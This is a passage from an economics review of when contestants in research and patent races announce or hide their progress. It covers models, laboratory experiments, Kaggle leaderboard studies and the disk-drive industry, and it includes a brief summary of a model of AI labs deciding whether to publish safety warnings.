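In one example, two firms can invest in the same project, which costs 0.7, has a 50% chance of being good and earns 1 if it is. If the project is bad, each firm discovers this at a rate of 0.8 per year. If the firms announce every such discovery, they invest after 0.53 years without one, but if they hide them, neither invests before 1.06 years.

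Announcements bring investment forward but don't raise the firms' expected profit. Whether or not firms reveal their failures, they invest when they are 70% sure that the project is good, which makes their expected profit zero. A firm that waited for better odds would lose the race to a rival willing to accept slightly worse ones. In both cases, some firm invests in 43% of the bad projects.

Bobtcheff and colleagues find several cases where this result does not hold. An organiser who gains more from a success, or loses less from a failure, than the firms do prefers announcements because they bring investment forward. With the numbers above, an organiser whose loss from a failure is more than 7/3 times their gain from a success prefers secrecy.

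When one firm reveals more than the other, the more secretive firm learns faster and makes a profit, so welfare is highest when the two differ most in openness. Making both firms more open by the same amount can reduce welfare when the loser gets little or nothing, but raises it when the reward for coming second is large enough.

A chasing contest is closer to this unequal case, because the chaser always knows the leader's score but the leader may not know the chaser's. The claim that disclosure makes no difference is therefore little help to a supervisor deciding whether to tell the student.

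### Drawing level as evidence about the prize

The leader may also doubt that the prize is worth winning. In the full version of their best-of-three contest, Beccuti and Möller assume the prize is equally likely to be worth 1 or nothing. Each contestant receives a private signal, which can be bad only if the prize is worthless. Contestants see who wins each battle but not how hard their rival tried.

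A player with a bad signal about the prize does not try to win it. A chaser who tried and lost the first battle can infer that the leader also had a good signal. The leader cannot tell whether the chaser tried and was unlucky or never tried because of a bad signal. The first battle therefore makes the chaser more optimistic about the prize and the leader more pessimistic.

This partly offsets the discouragement effect, most effectively when a worthless prize produces a bad signal 59% of the time. The table gives the efforts of two contestants with good signals in that case.

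| | Both see both signals | Signals are private |
|---|---|---|
| First battle, each | 0.140 | 0.109 |
| Second battle, leader | 0.120 | 0.099 |
| Second battle, chaser | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Third battle, each | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| Chance of a third battle | 25% | 32% |

Contestants put less effort into becoming the leader, but they are more likely to reach the third battle, which takes a lot of effort. Sometimes one contestant also works without knowing that the other had a bad signal. Averaged over all signals, total effort rises from 0.320 to 0.344.

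The leader also reacts more strongly when the chaser draws level. The chaser must have tried, so it must have had a good signal. The leader's estimate of the prize rises from 0.60 to 0.85, and its effort more than doubles, from 0.099 to 0.213. The leader works harder both because it has lost its lead and because the news about the prize is better.

In the published version of the paper, Möller and Beccuti (2025) report that private information often raises total effort and can even make the contestant behind more motivated than the leader. The private information in their contest is how much each contestant values the prize, and the score is always public. Hiding the score as well would remove the evidence that encourages the contestant behind.

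### Which message wins

A leader who would continue anyway usually has reason to work harder after a rival's breakthrough. Finishing soon matters more once the lead is gone, and any evidence that the project works or the prize is valuable strengthens that reason.

The two messages conflict when the leader is deciding whether to continue at all. Proof that the project works outweighs the lost lead if

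b < (chance of winning when level) / (chance of winning when ahead),

where b is the leader's belief, just before the alarm, that the project can succeed. Both chances assume that it can. In the student's race, with one year left, the ratio is 43/58, or 74%. It is 90% with three months left, when a head start over someone who needs two breakthroughs adds little, and falls to 67% with unlimited time. A leader who is more confident than this finds the project less attractive after an alarm.

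The organiser must also consider what the leader infers from silence. With the student's prize of 4 and cost of 1, the best policy depends on the student's initial probability that the early result was real. Below 57%, the student works only after an alarm, so the supervisor should announce a replication. Between 57% and 67%, the student would work under secrecy but give up if told there was no progress, so the supervisor should say nothing. Above 67%, the student works under either policy, and announcements can change only how hard the student works.

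## Whether a contestant would reveal its own progress

So far the supervisor has decided what the student hears. But an assistant who gets a first result could also tell the student directly. Whether the assistant would want to do this depends on how the student would respond.

### Why the chaser keeps quiet

A chaser that has drawn level works unopposed until the leader starts, so it wants the leader to idle for as long as possible. Suppose the chaser in the running example makes its first breakthrough after exactly one year. Chen and Liu's formula for the chaser's payoff then gives these values.

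| What the leader believes | Leader starts (years) | Chaser wins | Rest of the race is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chaser has drawn level | 1.195 | 51% | 1.13 |
| It may or may not have | 1.398 | 56% | 1.25 |
| It has no breakthrough and has given up | 1.489 | 58% | 1.30 |

Telling the leader would reduce the chaser's expected payoff from the rest of the race by about 0.13, or a tenth. In this example, revealing any first breakthrough would hurt the chaser, because it gives up at 1.231 years, before the leader has started. If the leader were already working, the news would change nothing, and the chaser would be indifferent to revealing it.

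If announcements were voluntary, the race would therefore unfold as a hidden contest. A supervisor who wants the student to hear an alarm must sound it or require the assistant to report. Chen and Liu note that many technology startups keep a low profile for the same reason. Their example is OpenAI, which they say publicised ChatGPT only once it had a considerable advantage over Google and Facebook. Startups also stay quiet for other reasons, such as to improve a product with a small group of users before launching it.

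The chaser would want to reveal its progress if the news made the leader give up. This cannot happen in Chen and Liu's model, where a leader who has started always does better by continuing, even against a level rival. But suppose a leader without present bias must pay a one-off cost of 1.6 to resume an abandoned project. One year is left, the prize is 4 and effort costs 1 a year. Before subtracting the cost of resuming, the leader can expect to gain 1.90 if the chaser is out of the race and 1.30 if the chaser is level, so it would resume only in the first case. A level chaser would therefore reveal its result at once, because doing so would raise its chance of winning from 43% to 63%.

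### News that discourages one rival and spurs another

Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, asks whether firms would reveal their progress if they could prove it without giving away any technology. The race is the same as Grossman and Shapiro's, except that each firm's progress is private unless the firm reveals it. A firm that works at speed e makes breakthroughs at rate e, at a cost of ½αe² per unit of time. When both firms know each other's progress, a rival's first breakthrough slows a firm with none and speeds up a firm with one, as in Grossman and Shapiro's example.

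Kocourek proves that once one firm has revealed a breakthrough, the other never reveals its own. The rival hearing the news would already have one breakthrough and would respond by working harder. A chasing contest begins in this position because the leader's breakthrough is already public. The chaser's preference for secrecy therefore doesn't depend on the leader's procrastination or on the deadline.

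Whether to reveal first is a closer decision, because revealing a breakthrough discourages a rival that has none but spurs a rival that has one or gets one later. It also puts the revealing firm at a disadvantage, since its rival now knows where both firms stand and will keep its own progress secret. If both firms have one breakthrough and only one has revealed it, the other works harder and is better off.

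Which effect is larger depends on how hard the research is, measured by αr/v, where r is the discount rate and v the value of the patent. Kocourek finds numerically that firms never reveal if this index is below about 0.111, because the rival will probably catch up soon, leaving little time to discourage it. Firms reveal at once if the index is above about 0.171, because a rival without a breakthrough will probably go a long time before making one. Between these values, each firm reveals with some probability until a certain date and then stays silent.

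The index is hard to observe, but it corresponds to the gain a firm with no competitor could expect from the project. Firms reveal their progress at once if this expected gain is below 26% of the patent's value, and never if it is above 35%.

Kocourek also lets the firms differ. A firm that may already have a breakthrough at the start is more willing to reveal it. If one firm's effort costs twice as much as the other's, in some cases the stronger, lower-cost firm reveals a breakthrough at once, up to some date, while the higher-cost firm never does.

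The firms' expected profits are higher when revealing progress is optional than when it is compulsory, though the difference is well under one percent at most levels of difficulty. Kocourek does not calculate which rule is better for the people waiting for the product.

### A leader who announces a pending patent

Patent offices usually keep an application secret for 18 months, yet many firms issue a press release as soon as they file. In *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025) propose that these firms are trying to influence a competitor, and they test this explanation on American press releases.

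In their model, a technology leader may have a better technology. If it does, it has applied for a patent and can prove this. If it doesn't, it has nothing to announce. A follower hears an announcement or nothing, then decides whether to research its own version. The two firms compete, the patent office publishes any application, the follower learns whether its research succeeded, and the firms compete again.

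An announcement affects the follower's research in two ways. It reduces the reward, because the follower can no longer hope to be the only firm with the technology. But it also shows that the technology works, which raises the follower's estimate of its own chances. If θ is the initial probability that the leader has the technology and θ̂ is the follower's belief after hearing or not hearing an announcement, the follower expects its research to succeed with probability

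(1 − τ)θ + τθ̂,

where τ (tau) measures how closely the two firms' research prospects are related.

Angenendt and Ganglmair illustrate the model with θ at 50% and a research cost of 0.33. A firm earns 3 if it alone has the technology and 1 if neither firm does. The follower needs a licence, which costs 1.5, if the patent is valid and it has no version of its own that avoids the patent. Successful research spares the follower this fee in a quarter of cases.

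Suppose the firms' prospects are only weakly related, with τ at 0.2. A follower who is sure that the leader lacks the technology expects to succeed 40% of the time and to earn 2 more if it does. Research is worth 0.80 to it, well above the cost. A follower who knows that the leader has the technology expects to succeed 60% of the time, but success saves it only 0.375 in licence fees on average. Research is worth only 0.225 to it, so it gives up, and the leader gains the 0.225 in fees it would otherwise have lost.

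The leader has to weigh this gain against the effect on current competition. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce (competition in strategic substitutes), a follower who learns that its rival is strong usually cuts back, which helps the leader. When they compete on price (competition in strategic complements), the follower usually becomes more aggressive. Gal-Or showed in 1986 that firms should disclose low costs when they compete on quantity and hide them when they compete on price.

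The threat to the follower's research changes this advice. Suppose the firms compete on price, and the leader would earn 0.30 more today if the follower were sure the leader had no new technology than if the follower knew it did. If a leader with the technology always announced it, the follower would take silence to mean that the leader had none. The leader would then gain 0.30 by staying silent, more than the 0.225 it would lose. If the leader never announced, a follower who heard nothing would still see a 50% chance that the leader had the technology, and silence would gain the leader only 0.15. A leader with the technology therefore announces it two thirds of the time. A follower who hears nothing is then 25% sure that the leader has the technology, and the leader gains exactly as much from silence as it loses, 0.225.

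If τ is 0.9, the same announcement instead leads the follower to do research it would otherwise not do, because hearing that the technology works raises its expected chance of success to 95%. The leader may then stay silent even when the firms compete on quantity. If τ is between about 0.64 and 0.78, an announcement does not change the follower's decision, and Gal-Or's advice holds.

### The evidence from press releases

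Angenendt and Ganglmair searched for American press releases about patent applications from 2015 to 2021. In 1,797 of the about 30,000 results, a firm announced its own pending patent. They assigned these firms to narrowly defined industries and recorded whether each industry had at least one announcement.

They estimated the type of competition from listed firms' quarterly accounts, by checking whether a firm's marginal profit tends to rise or fall when its competitors sell more. Each firm counts as +1 if it tends to rise (complements) or −1 if it tends to fall (substitutes), and an industry's score is the average. They measured how closely research prospects are related by the similarity of the product descriptions in firms' annual reports.

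Firms announced pending patents in 56 of 159 industries with substitutes (35%) and in 45 of 151 with complements (30%). This gap is in the predicted direction but is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The regressions give stronger support. With controls for product similarity and the share of firms with fewer than five employees, the coefficient on the competition score is −0.755, with a standard error of 0.327. The odds of an announcement are thus about 36% lower in an industry that scores 0.3 than in one that scores −0.3. Announcements are also rarer in industries where firms' products are more alike (coefficient −6.317, standard error 2.401), as the model predicts.

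These are correlations across industries, and several other explanations fit them. The regressions do not control for the number of firms, and an industry with more firms has more chances to produce at least one press release. Announcements are more common in industries with many very small firms, which suggests some announcements are aimed at investors. Product similarity may reflect how fiercely firms compete as well as how much they can learn from each other's research.

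Angenendt and Ganglmair do not test their third prediction, that the type of competition matters more where research prospects are closely related. Testing it would require an interaction between the two measures. They say they dropped 22 industries with no clear type of competition, but the first regression has 332 observations, the number with those industries included. Most importantly for a race, the data show when firms announce but not whether their competitors then do less research.

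### When a large prize leads to secrecy

A firm sometimes has a reason to reveal a breakthrough because it can sell it to its rival. Kim and Poggi include this possibility in their race, where two firms can either develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and offer its rival a licence, or keep it secret and use it alone.

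Secrecy is risky if the rival might find the same technology and patent it. Many patent systems reduce this risk with a prior-use defence, which lets a firm keep using a technology it discovered independently. Kim and Poggi write β for the probability that such a defence succeeds (different from the β used for the leader's present bias).

Suppose the old technology takes six years on average to produce the product. Finding the new technology takes three years, and developing the product with it takes one more. Each firm spends 1 a year, and the defence always succeeds. The table shows what a firm can expect when it has just found the new technology and its rival has not yet done so.

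| Prize | Patent and license | Keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25.57 | 25.38 |
| 60 | 51.29 | 51.63 |

The firm prefers secrecy if the prize is above 41. The rival learns from a patent that it is behind, and its best response is to stop looking for the new technology and develop the product with the old one. It can buy a licence instead, but having the option to use the old technology lowers the fee it will pay. If the firm keeps its discovery secret, the rival goes on searching for a technology that the firm already has. The value of wasting the rival's time grows with the prize, but part of the licence fee comes from saved research costs, which do not depend on the prize.

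With a weaker defence, the firm has more reason to patent before its rival does. If the defence succeeds 90% of the time, firms in this example patent and license as long as the prize is below 83. If it succeeds 80% of the time or less, they do so however large the prize is. Complete secrecy therefore requires both a large prize and a strong defence. Kim and Poggi also find intermediate cases in which neither full disclosure nor full secrecy is an equilibrium. In these cases, they expect firms to patent only some of the time.

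Secrecy delays the product, which in this example arrives after 2.38 years on average if the firms hide the new technology and after 2.00 years if they license it. Kim and Poggi attribute the delay to the firms not sharing the technology and to each directing its research without knowing what the other has found. Nearly all of the delay in this example comes from not sharing the technology, since the product would still take 2.36 years if the firms could see each other's discoveries but not use them.

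A larger prize can therefore delay an innovation if it stops firms from sharing what they find. In the chasing contest, the assistant's first result has no such resale value because the student already has one, so the assistant has even less reason to reveal it.

### What silence gives away

A contestant who says nothing may still reveal something if its rival knows that it could have spoken. Ewerhart and Lareida (2024), in *Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests*, study contestants who have private information about their costs, their ability or how much they value the prize, and who can prove it if they wish. They find that if one contestant is clearly the favourite whatever the private information turns out to be, inferences from silence lead both to reveal everything, and this is the only equilibrium outcome.

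For example, suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 1, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. A unit of effort costs the favourite 1. It costs the underdog either 2 or 4, with equal probability, and only the underdog knows which.

| Underdog's cost | Favourite's effort if it knows | Underdog's gain if the favourite knows | Underdog's gain if it does not |
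|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.157 |
| 4 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.021 |

A favourite who does not know how strong the underdog is puts in an effort of 0.182. The weaker type of underdog can reduce this to 0.160 by proving its weakness, which nearly doubles its expected gain. The stronger type would prefer to be mistaken for the weaker one, but once all weaker underdogs prove their weakness, the favourite can infer that an underdog who offers no proof is strong. Ewerhart and Lareida find that the strongest type of favourite similarly reveals its strength to discourage the underdog.

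Like the stronger underdog, a chaser with one breakthrough would be exposed by its silence if a chaser without one could prove that it had none. An assistant who is still trying for a first result would gladly show the student an empty notebook, because the student would then relax. If the assistant showed no notebook, the student would conclude that the assistant had found something. In most research, though, nobody can prove that they have no hidden result. Kocourek assumes this explicitly, and it is why the chaser can stay silent without revealing its breakthrough.

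Ewerhart and Lareida find that contestants always ignore unverifiable claims, such as "nothing yet", even when a trustworthy third party passes them on. A supervisor who only relays what the assistant says therefore does not help the student. The alarm in a public contest works because the organiser sees the breakthrough directly. Ewerhart and Lareida also find that full disclosure can break down if the contestants are too similar or can commit themselves in advance.

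In Kim and Poggi's race, when one firm applies for a patent, a rival that has already found the technology can appeal at no cost by showing its own research. Such a rival would always appeal, so a firm that stays silent reveals that it has not found the technology.

Rivals can infer much less from a contestant's silence if disclosure is burdensome or if many contestants have nothing to disclose. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that may find evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish a warning. The warning helps others protect themselves, but it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, and a rival may speed up its research in response. Each laboratory also faces a reporting burden that varies from case to case.

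In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories with such evidence are technically advanced. The advanced laboratories have the most to lose if the rival speeds up, so they publish only 18% of the time, while the others publish 28% of the time. The rival takes this into account, so after a warning it puts the chance that the laboratory is advanced at 60% instead of 70%. If the rival hears nothing, its estimate falls only from 22% to 20%, because most silent laboratories had no evidence to publish.

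In this model, advanced laboratories don't disclose their progress because the rival could still catch up. Ding points out that if the lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival, so the laboratories furthest ahead would have a reason to disclose it.

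## What experiments and real races show

The theory of announcements predicts when a leader starts work. An experimenter would need three things to test it directly: a leader who can choose when to work, a chaser whose progress the experimenter can hide, and random selection of the races that have announcements. None of the studies below has all three.

The experimenter would also need to record starts after an alarm separately from starts after silence, because the two effects partly cancel in an average. In the running example, an alarm brings the leader's start forward by more than ten weeks compared with a hidden contest, and silence delays it by almost five weeks. An alarm has sounded in about half of the races still running at 1.195 years, so the average planned start in those races is only about three weeks earlier with announcements than without.

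Most studies measure how much work contestants do, not when they start. They can still show whether leaders relax when they see they are ahead, whether leaders work harder when a rival catches up, whether contestants who fall behind give up, and whether people treat a rival's results as evidence about the project.

### Feedback and total effort

Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, study two players who each bid twice for a prize worth 1. The higher total bid wins, and both players pay everything they bid, so bids represent effort they cannot recover. Before the second bid, each player learns something about the other's first bid, under a rule the organiser sets in advance.

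In theory, the disclosure rule makes no difference to total effort. The two players' bids add up to 1 on average, and neither expects to gain. Suppose one player opens with 0.25, the other opens with nothing, and both see this. The player behind then gives up a quarter of the time, so the lead is worth 0.25, the same as the leader's opening bid. On average, the player ahead bids 0.53 in total and the player behind bids 0.47. If both opened with nothing, each would bid 0.50. Goel and colleagues prove the result for every rule under which each possible message has a smallest bid that triggers it, and separately for a rule that reveals only who bid more. Both proofs assume that players do not choose their first bids at random.

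An experiment tested the prediction on 180 students at NYU Abu Dhabi, in 12 sessions, with a prize of 20 dirhams. Each student played five rounds under each of four rules, against a new random opponent every round. The order of the rules varied between sessions. The table gives both players' bids as a multiple of the prize.

| What players learned about the rival's first bid | Average total bids | 95% confidence interval |
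|---|---|---|
| The exact amount | 1.072 | 1.034 to 1.110 |
| Whether it was higher or lower than their own | 1.087 | 1.046 to 1.127 |
| Whether it was at least a quarter of the prize | 1.070 | 1.027 to 1.112 |
| Whether it was at least half of the prize | 1.076 | 1.038 to 1.115 |

Students bid 7 to 9% more than theory predicts, and the excess is about the same under every rule. None of the six comparisons between rules shows a detectable difference (the smallest p-value is 0.58), but the standard errors don't rule out a gap of up to about 7% of the prize between the first two rules.

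All four rules gave the players some information, and the only rounds without feedback were for practice. The experiment therefore compares ways of announcing progress and cannot show what happens when an organiser announces nothing. Players also lost nothing by waiting, because a late bid counted as much as an early one, whereas a leader who waits in a chasing contest has less time to make a breakthrough.

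Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, compared announcing progress with silence. They paired 96 students at Purdue University in contests of ten periods. In each period, a player could pay $1 to draw a random score, and the player with the best score at the end won $10. Each student played eight contests in which players saw only their own scores and eight with a leaderboard that showed the best score so far. Half the sessions started with the leaderboard contests.

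The two players made 8.50 draws per contest without the leaderboard and 7.54 with it, a statistically significant fall of 11%. The model predicted a larger fall, from 8.36 to 6.34.

This experiment comes closest to a direct test, because players chose when to work and the experimenters controlled whether players saw a rival's progress. But neither player began with a lead, and the leaderboard gave information to both, whereas an announcement in a chasing contest gives new information only to the leader. A player who was ahead could also win without further work, while Chen and Liu's leader still needs a breakthrough.

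Public leaderboards seem to have the opposite effect on Kaggle, a website that hosts contests to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) studies 57 of these contests, which on average lasted 82 days, attracted 894 teams and offered a prize of about $30,500. Every contest had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall estimated a model of the teams' decisions and used it to simulate the same contests without one. They estimate that the leaderboard raises the number of submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7%, mostly because strong teams submit more.

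They also ran 44 contests on Kaggle for students at the University of Illinois and included a leaderboard in a randomly chosen half. The leaderboard significantly increased both the number of submissions and the best score. This supports the simulation's result, which otherwise depends on the model's assumptions.

One of those assumptions is that a team that finishes a submission either starts the next one immediately or quits for good. Teams in the model therefore cannot put off work, which is the behaviour that Chen and Liu study. In the data, about 20% of submissions arrive in the last tenth of a contest and only 6% in the first tenth. Lemus and Marshall attribute this late rush mainly to the growing number of active teams rather than to procrastination, because new teams join at a steady rate and the average time between a team's submissions gets longer as the contest goes on.

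### Why the leaderboard studies disagree

Differences in contest length probably explain much of the disagreement. In the last period of Hudja and colleagues' experiment, a player who is behind has one chance to overtake. A draw costs a tenth of the prize, so it is worthwhile only if it has at least a 10% chance of beating the leading score, which means that score can be no higher than 18.4. A player with many periods left could try several times, so the same score would be less discouraging. Hudja and colleagues' model predicts that a leaderboard would increase the number of draws in a long enough contest.

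Kaggle teams have far more chances to catch up than players in the laboratory, who could make at most ten draws each. The best-scoring quarter of Kaggle teams make an average of 40 submissions each.

The cost of effort cannot explain the disagreement. Lemus and Marshall find that leaderboards help more when submissions are expensive relative to the prize, because teams that know nothing about their rivals stop early for fear of wasting effort. A leaderboard should therefore have helped in the laboratory, where each draw cost a tenth of the prize. At that rate, a Kaggle team that made 40 submissions would spend four times the prize.

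Lemus and Marshall also find that leaderboards help more when strong teams' scores vary widely, which makes the lead change more often. The number of contestants may also matter, since the laboratory contests had two players and the Kaggle contests had hundreds of teams of very different ability. Neither study varied only the length of a contest, so the explanation based on length is still untested.

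A chasing contest resembles both settings. Like the laboratory contest, it has only two contestants and a fixed deadline, but the deadline can be distant. The overall effect of a leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to what an alarm would do, and the reactions of the contestants who were ahead are more useful.

### Leaders who can see their lead

Hudja and colleagues report how often the player in front paid for another draw. These players had the same information about their own score in both kinds of contest, but they could see that it was the best score only when there was a leaderboard.

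| Leading score | Leader sees the leaderboard | Drew in period 2 | Drew in period 6 | Drew in period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or less | No | 81% | 42% | 33% |
| 15 or less | Yes | 61% | 21% | 20% |
| Above 15 | No | 28% | 13% | 9% |
| Above 15 | Yes | 15% | 4% | 6% |

Leaders worked less in every case when they knew they were ahead. Among those with a score of 15 or less, the share who drew in the sixth period was half as large when they knew. This is the clearest evidence here that reassuring news makes a leader relax.

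This happens in the model because a leader's draw in the last period changes the result only if the rival's draw beats the current best score and the leader's new draw beats the rival's. If each draw has probability q of beating the current best score, the probability of this is q²/2. When a draw costs a tenth of the prize, drawing is worthwhile for the leader only if q is at least 45%, which means a leading score of 6.4 or less. The player behind keeps drawing as long as the leading score is 18.4 or less. Without a leaderboard, each player stops once their own score reaches 12.2.

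The leader in this experiment relaxes because the current score may be enough to win, whereas Chen and Liu's leader does so because there is still time to work later. The experiment supports the general claim that people ease off when they can see they are ahead, but it cannot show that they would put off work they still have to do.

In Goel and colleagues' auction, players who were ahead relaxed much less than the theory predicts. The next table shows the average second bid when one player had opened with a bid of zero and the other had taken the lead. The averages come from the study's regressions for rounds in which players saw each other's exact bids.

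| Lead | Player ahead, predicted | Player ahead, estimated | Player behind, predicted | Player behind, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

With a lead of half the prize, the player ahead is predicted to make no further bid half of the time. The regression estimate is about one time in seven. Goel and colleagues conclude that increasing the lead lowers second bids only once the lead is fairly large, and by less than predicted. Based on the table, the players in front seem to account for most of the gap between the predicted and actual drop. But these estimates are rough, since the regressions explain only 1 or 2% of the variation in second bids.

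Players in a patent race also tended to slow down only when they were well ahead. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 participants run 470 races. The first player to reach 16 points won 20 units of experimental money. In each round, a player could add nothing for free, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8 units. If both players invested, each received an extra point.

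In theory, a leader who is at least two points ahead should choose the low effort, which adds one point per round, because the rival should already have given up. But players who were two points ahead chose the higher effort in 73% of rounds. That share was 44% at three points ahead and 51% at four. With a lead of five or more, players chose the low effort 72% of the time.

Leaders who were two to four points ahead did nothing in only 3 or 4% of rounds. This is at most weak evidence against the idea that leaders idle, because these leaders had little reason to. The race had no fixed deadline, and adding one point at a time took little effort. Both players could also always see the score, so the experiment cannot show how a leader behaves while waiting for news.

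### What happens when the lead disappears

In Kassab and Xie's data, players made 12 to 14% more effort when level than when ahead. In the longer races, they added an average of 1.65 points per round when level and 1.47 when ahead. In races that started halfway to the finish, they added 1.76 and 1.54. An alarm should therefore raise leaders' effort by 12 to 14% if its main effect is to tell them that they have lost their advantage.

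However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of losing a lead. Kassab and Xie assigned the starting positions, but the players' own choices then determined who was ahead. Two players who are level late in a race may be level because both tend to work hard.

Other experiments have given less support to the theory. According to Kassab and Xie, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers' racing model and found that leaders did not invest more than followers, and that investment did not change with the gap between them as the model predicts.

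Lemus and Marshall studied what happened in Kaggle contests after a submission noticeably raised the best score on the leaderboard. Over the next twentieth of the contest, teams that would finish in the top ten made about 5% more submissions than before, while other teams made about 4% fewer. Strong contestants seem to respond to a rival's success by working harder, and weaker ones by easing off.

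Part of this difference may arise because Lemus and Marshall group teams by where they finished, and a team that works harder after a rival's success is more likely to finish in the top ten. The top ten also includes teams that never led. The result shows how many submissions teams made, but not whether the news made an idle leader resume work.

Lemus and Marshall find that big improvements arrive evenly over time, even though teams that expected to provoke strong rivals would have a reason to hold one back until just before the deadline. They suggest that teams either do not think this way or cannot tell in advance which submissions will do well, because Kaggle scores them on data the teams have not seen. A chaser in Chen and Liu's race, by contrast, knows when it has made a breakthrough, so it can choose to keep quiet about it.

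### Contestants who fall behind

The effect of announcements also depends on how long a chaser keeps trying, and people who are behind often persist for longer than theory predicts. In Kassab and Xie's race, a player two or more points behind should give up. But players two points behind made no effort in only 21% of rounds, and chose the highest effort in 61%. The share who made no effort rose to 33% at three points behind and 53% at four. Persisting rarely led to a win, since players who started ahead won about 95% of their races.

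On Kaggle, teams with little chance of winning are the most likely to be discouraged. Lemus and Marshall find that when a team falls one standard deviation further behind the best score, the chance that its latest submission is its last rises by 2.8 percentage points. When they separate the best-scoring quarter of teams from the rest, the increase is almost zero for the top quarter and 1.4 points for the others.

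Past effort may also keep people going. Under exact feedback in Goel and colleagues' auction, the chance that a player bid nothing more fell by about five percentage points for every tenth of the prize that both players had already spent. The players couldn't recover this money, so it should have made no difference.

In Chen and Liu's model, announcements can make the chaser give up sooner. A real chaser who has already worked for a year might carry on regardless, which would weaken this disadvantage of announcing. These studies don't show whether this happens, because none compares chasers who expect an announcement with those who expect secrecy.

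### Rivals' failures as evidence about the project

Drug development provides evidence on how firms react to news about whether a project can work. Regulators require companies to report clinical trial results, so firms can follow their rivals' progress fairly accurately. Bobtcheff and colleagues describe a study by Krieger (2021) of companies that saw a rival drop out of a research race. Companies whose own project used similar technology became more likely to abandon it.

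If these companies cared only about being first, a rival's exit would have encouraged them to continue. Their response suggests that the bad news about the technology outweighed the benefit of having one fewer competitor. The doctoral student faces the reverse trade-off when an assistant replicates the student's doubtful result.

Krieger's finding is about whether companies continue or quit after a rival fails. Companies that continue might still speed up or slow down. Companies may also react less strongly to a rival's early success, especially if their own results have already convinced them that the technology works.

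Learning that rivals have not yet succeeded can also make people doubt a project. Hudja and colleagues report that Deck and Kimbrough (2017) tested Halac and colleagues' contest in the laboratory. Deck and Kimbrough found that withholding information led to better results because it hid rivals' lack of success.

Reassurance is hard to test outside the laboratory because a leader who slows down after hearing no news of a rival's progress may feel safe or may have lost faith in the project. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling participants how often work produces a breakthrough, which competitors already know in Chen and Liu's model.

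### Leaders and followers in the disk-drive industry

Makers of computer disk drives raced for decades to store more data in less space. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, finds that firms behind the leader innovated more, even after controlling for technological opportunity, financing constraints, and the entry and exit of firms. The pattern is weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many new entrants. Firms in those situations had less reason to respond to a particular rival, which supports the view that the pattern comes from competition between firms.

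Lerner's result differs from Kassab and Xie's finding that players who are behind do the least. One possible reason is that a firm that is behind can learn from existing technology, while the leader has to invent something new. The same amount of work might then produce more innovation for the firm that is behind. A leader with a successful product also has less to gain from replacing it.

Lerner's result is consistent with leaders relaxing, but it does not show that they were waiting for news. Firms could see the drives their rivals sold, and Lerner compared firms in different positions, not leaders who knew more about their rivals with leaders who knew less.

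Lee (2010), in *Strategic Knowledge Disclosure*, studies what followed when leading disk-drive firms revealed their own technology between 1987 and 1999. Lee counts the ten firms with the largest market shares as leaders and measures disclosure by their patents, giving more weight to those that others cited often. In the year after leaders disclosed more, they launched next-generation products sooner, and firms outside the top ten launched theirs later. Those firms were also more likely to copy the leaders' components.

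Lee argues that disclosure can protect a lead by encouraging rivals to copy the current technology when they might otherwise develop a replacement. Interviews give this some support. A former Western Digital engineer recalled checking leaders' publications, patents and announcements for signs of where the technology was heading, and a manager at Samsung Electronics said the company had played "follow the leader" for a while.

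The statistical evidence is weaker because a firm with many important patents probably has more new technology to launch the following year, whether or not its rivals read the patents. These leaders also chose what to reveal, as did the firms in Angenendt and Ganglmair's study of press releases.

The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. Lee reports that each extra unit of disclosure raised the leaders' launch rate by 1% and lowered the other firms' rate by 3.4%. But the disclosure measure for leaders has a standard deviation of more than 11,000 units. At 1% per unit, an increase of that size would imply an impossibly large effect. The estimates are therefore at most a guide to the direction of the relationship.

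Even that direction concerns news travelling from the leader to its followers. Lee did not measure what the leaders knew about their followers' unreleased products, which is the information an alarm would give them.
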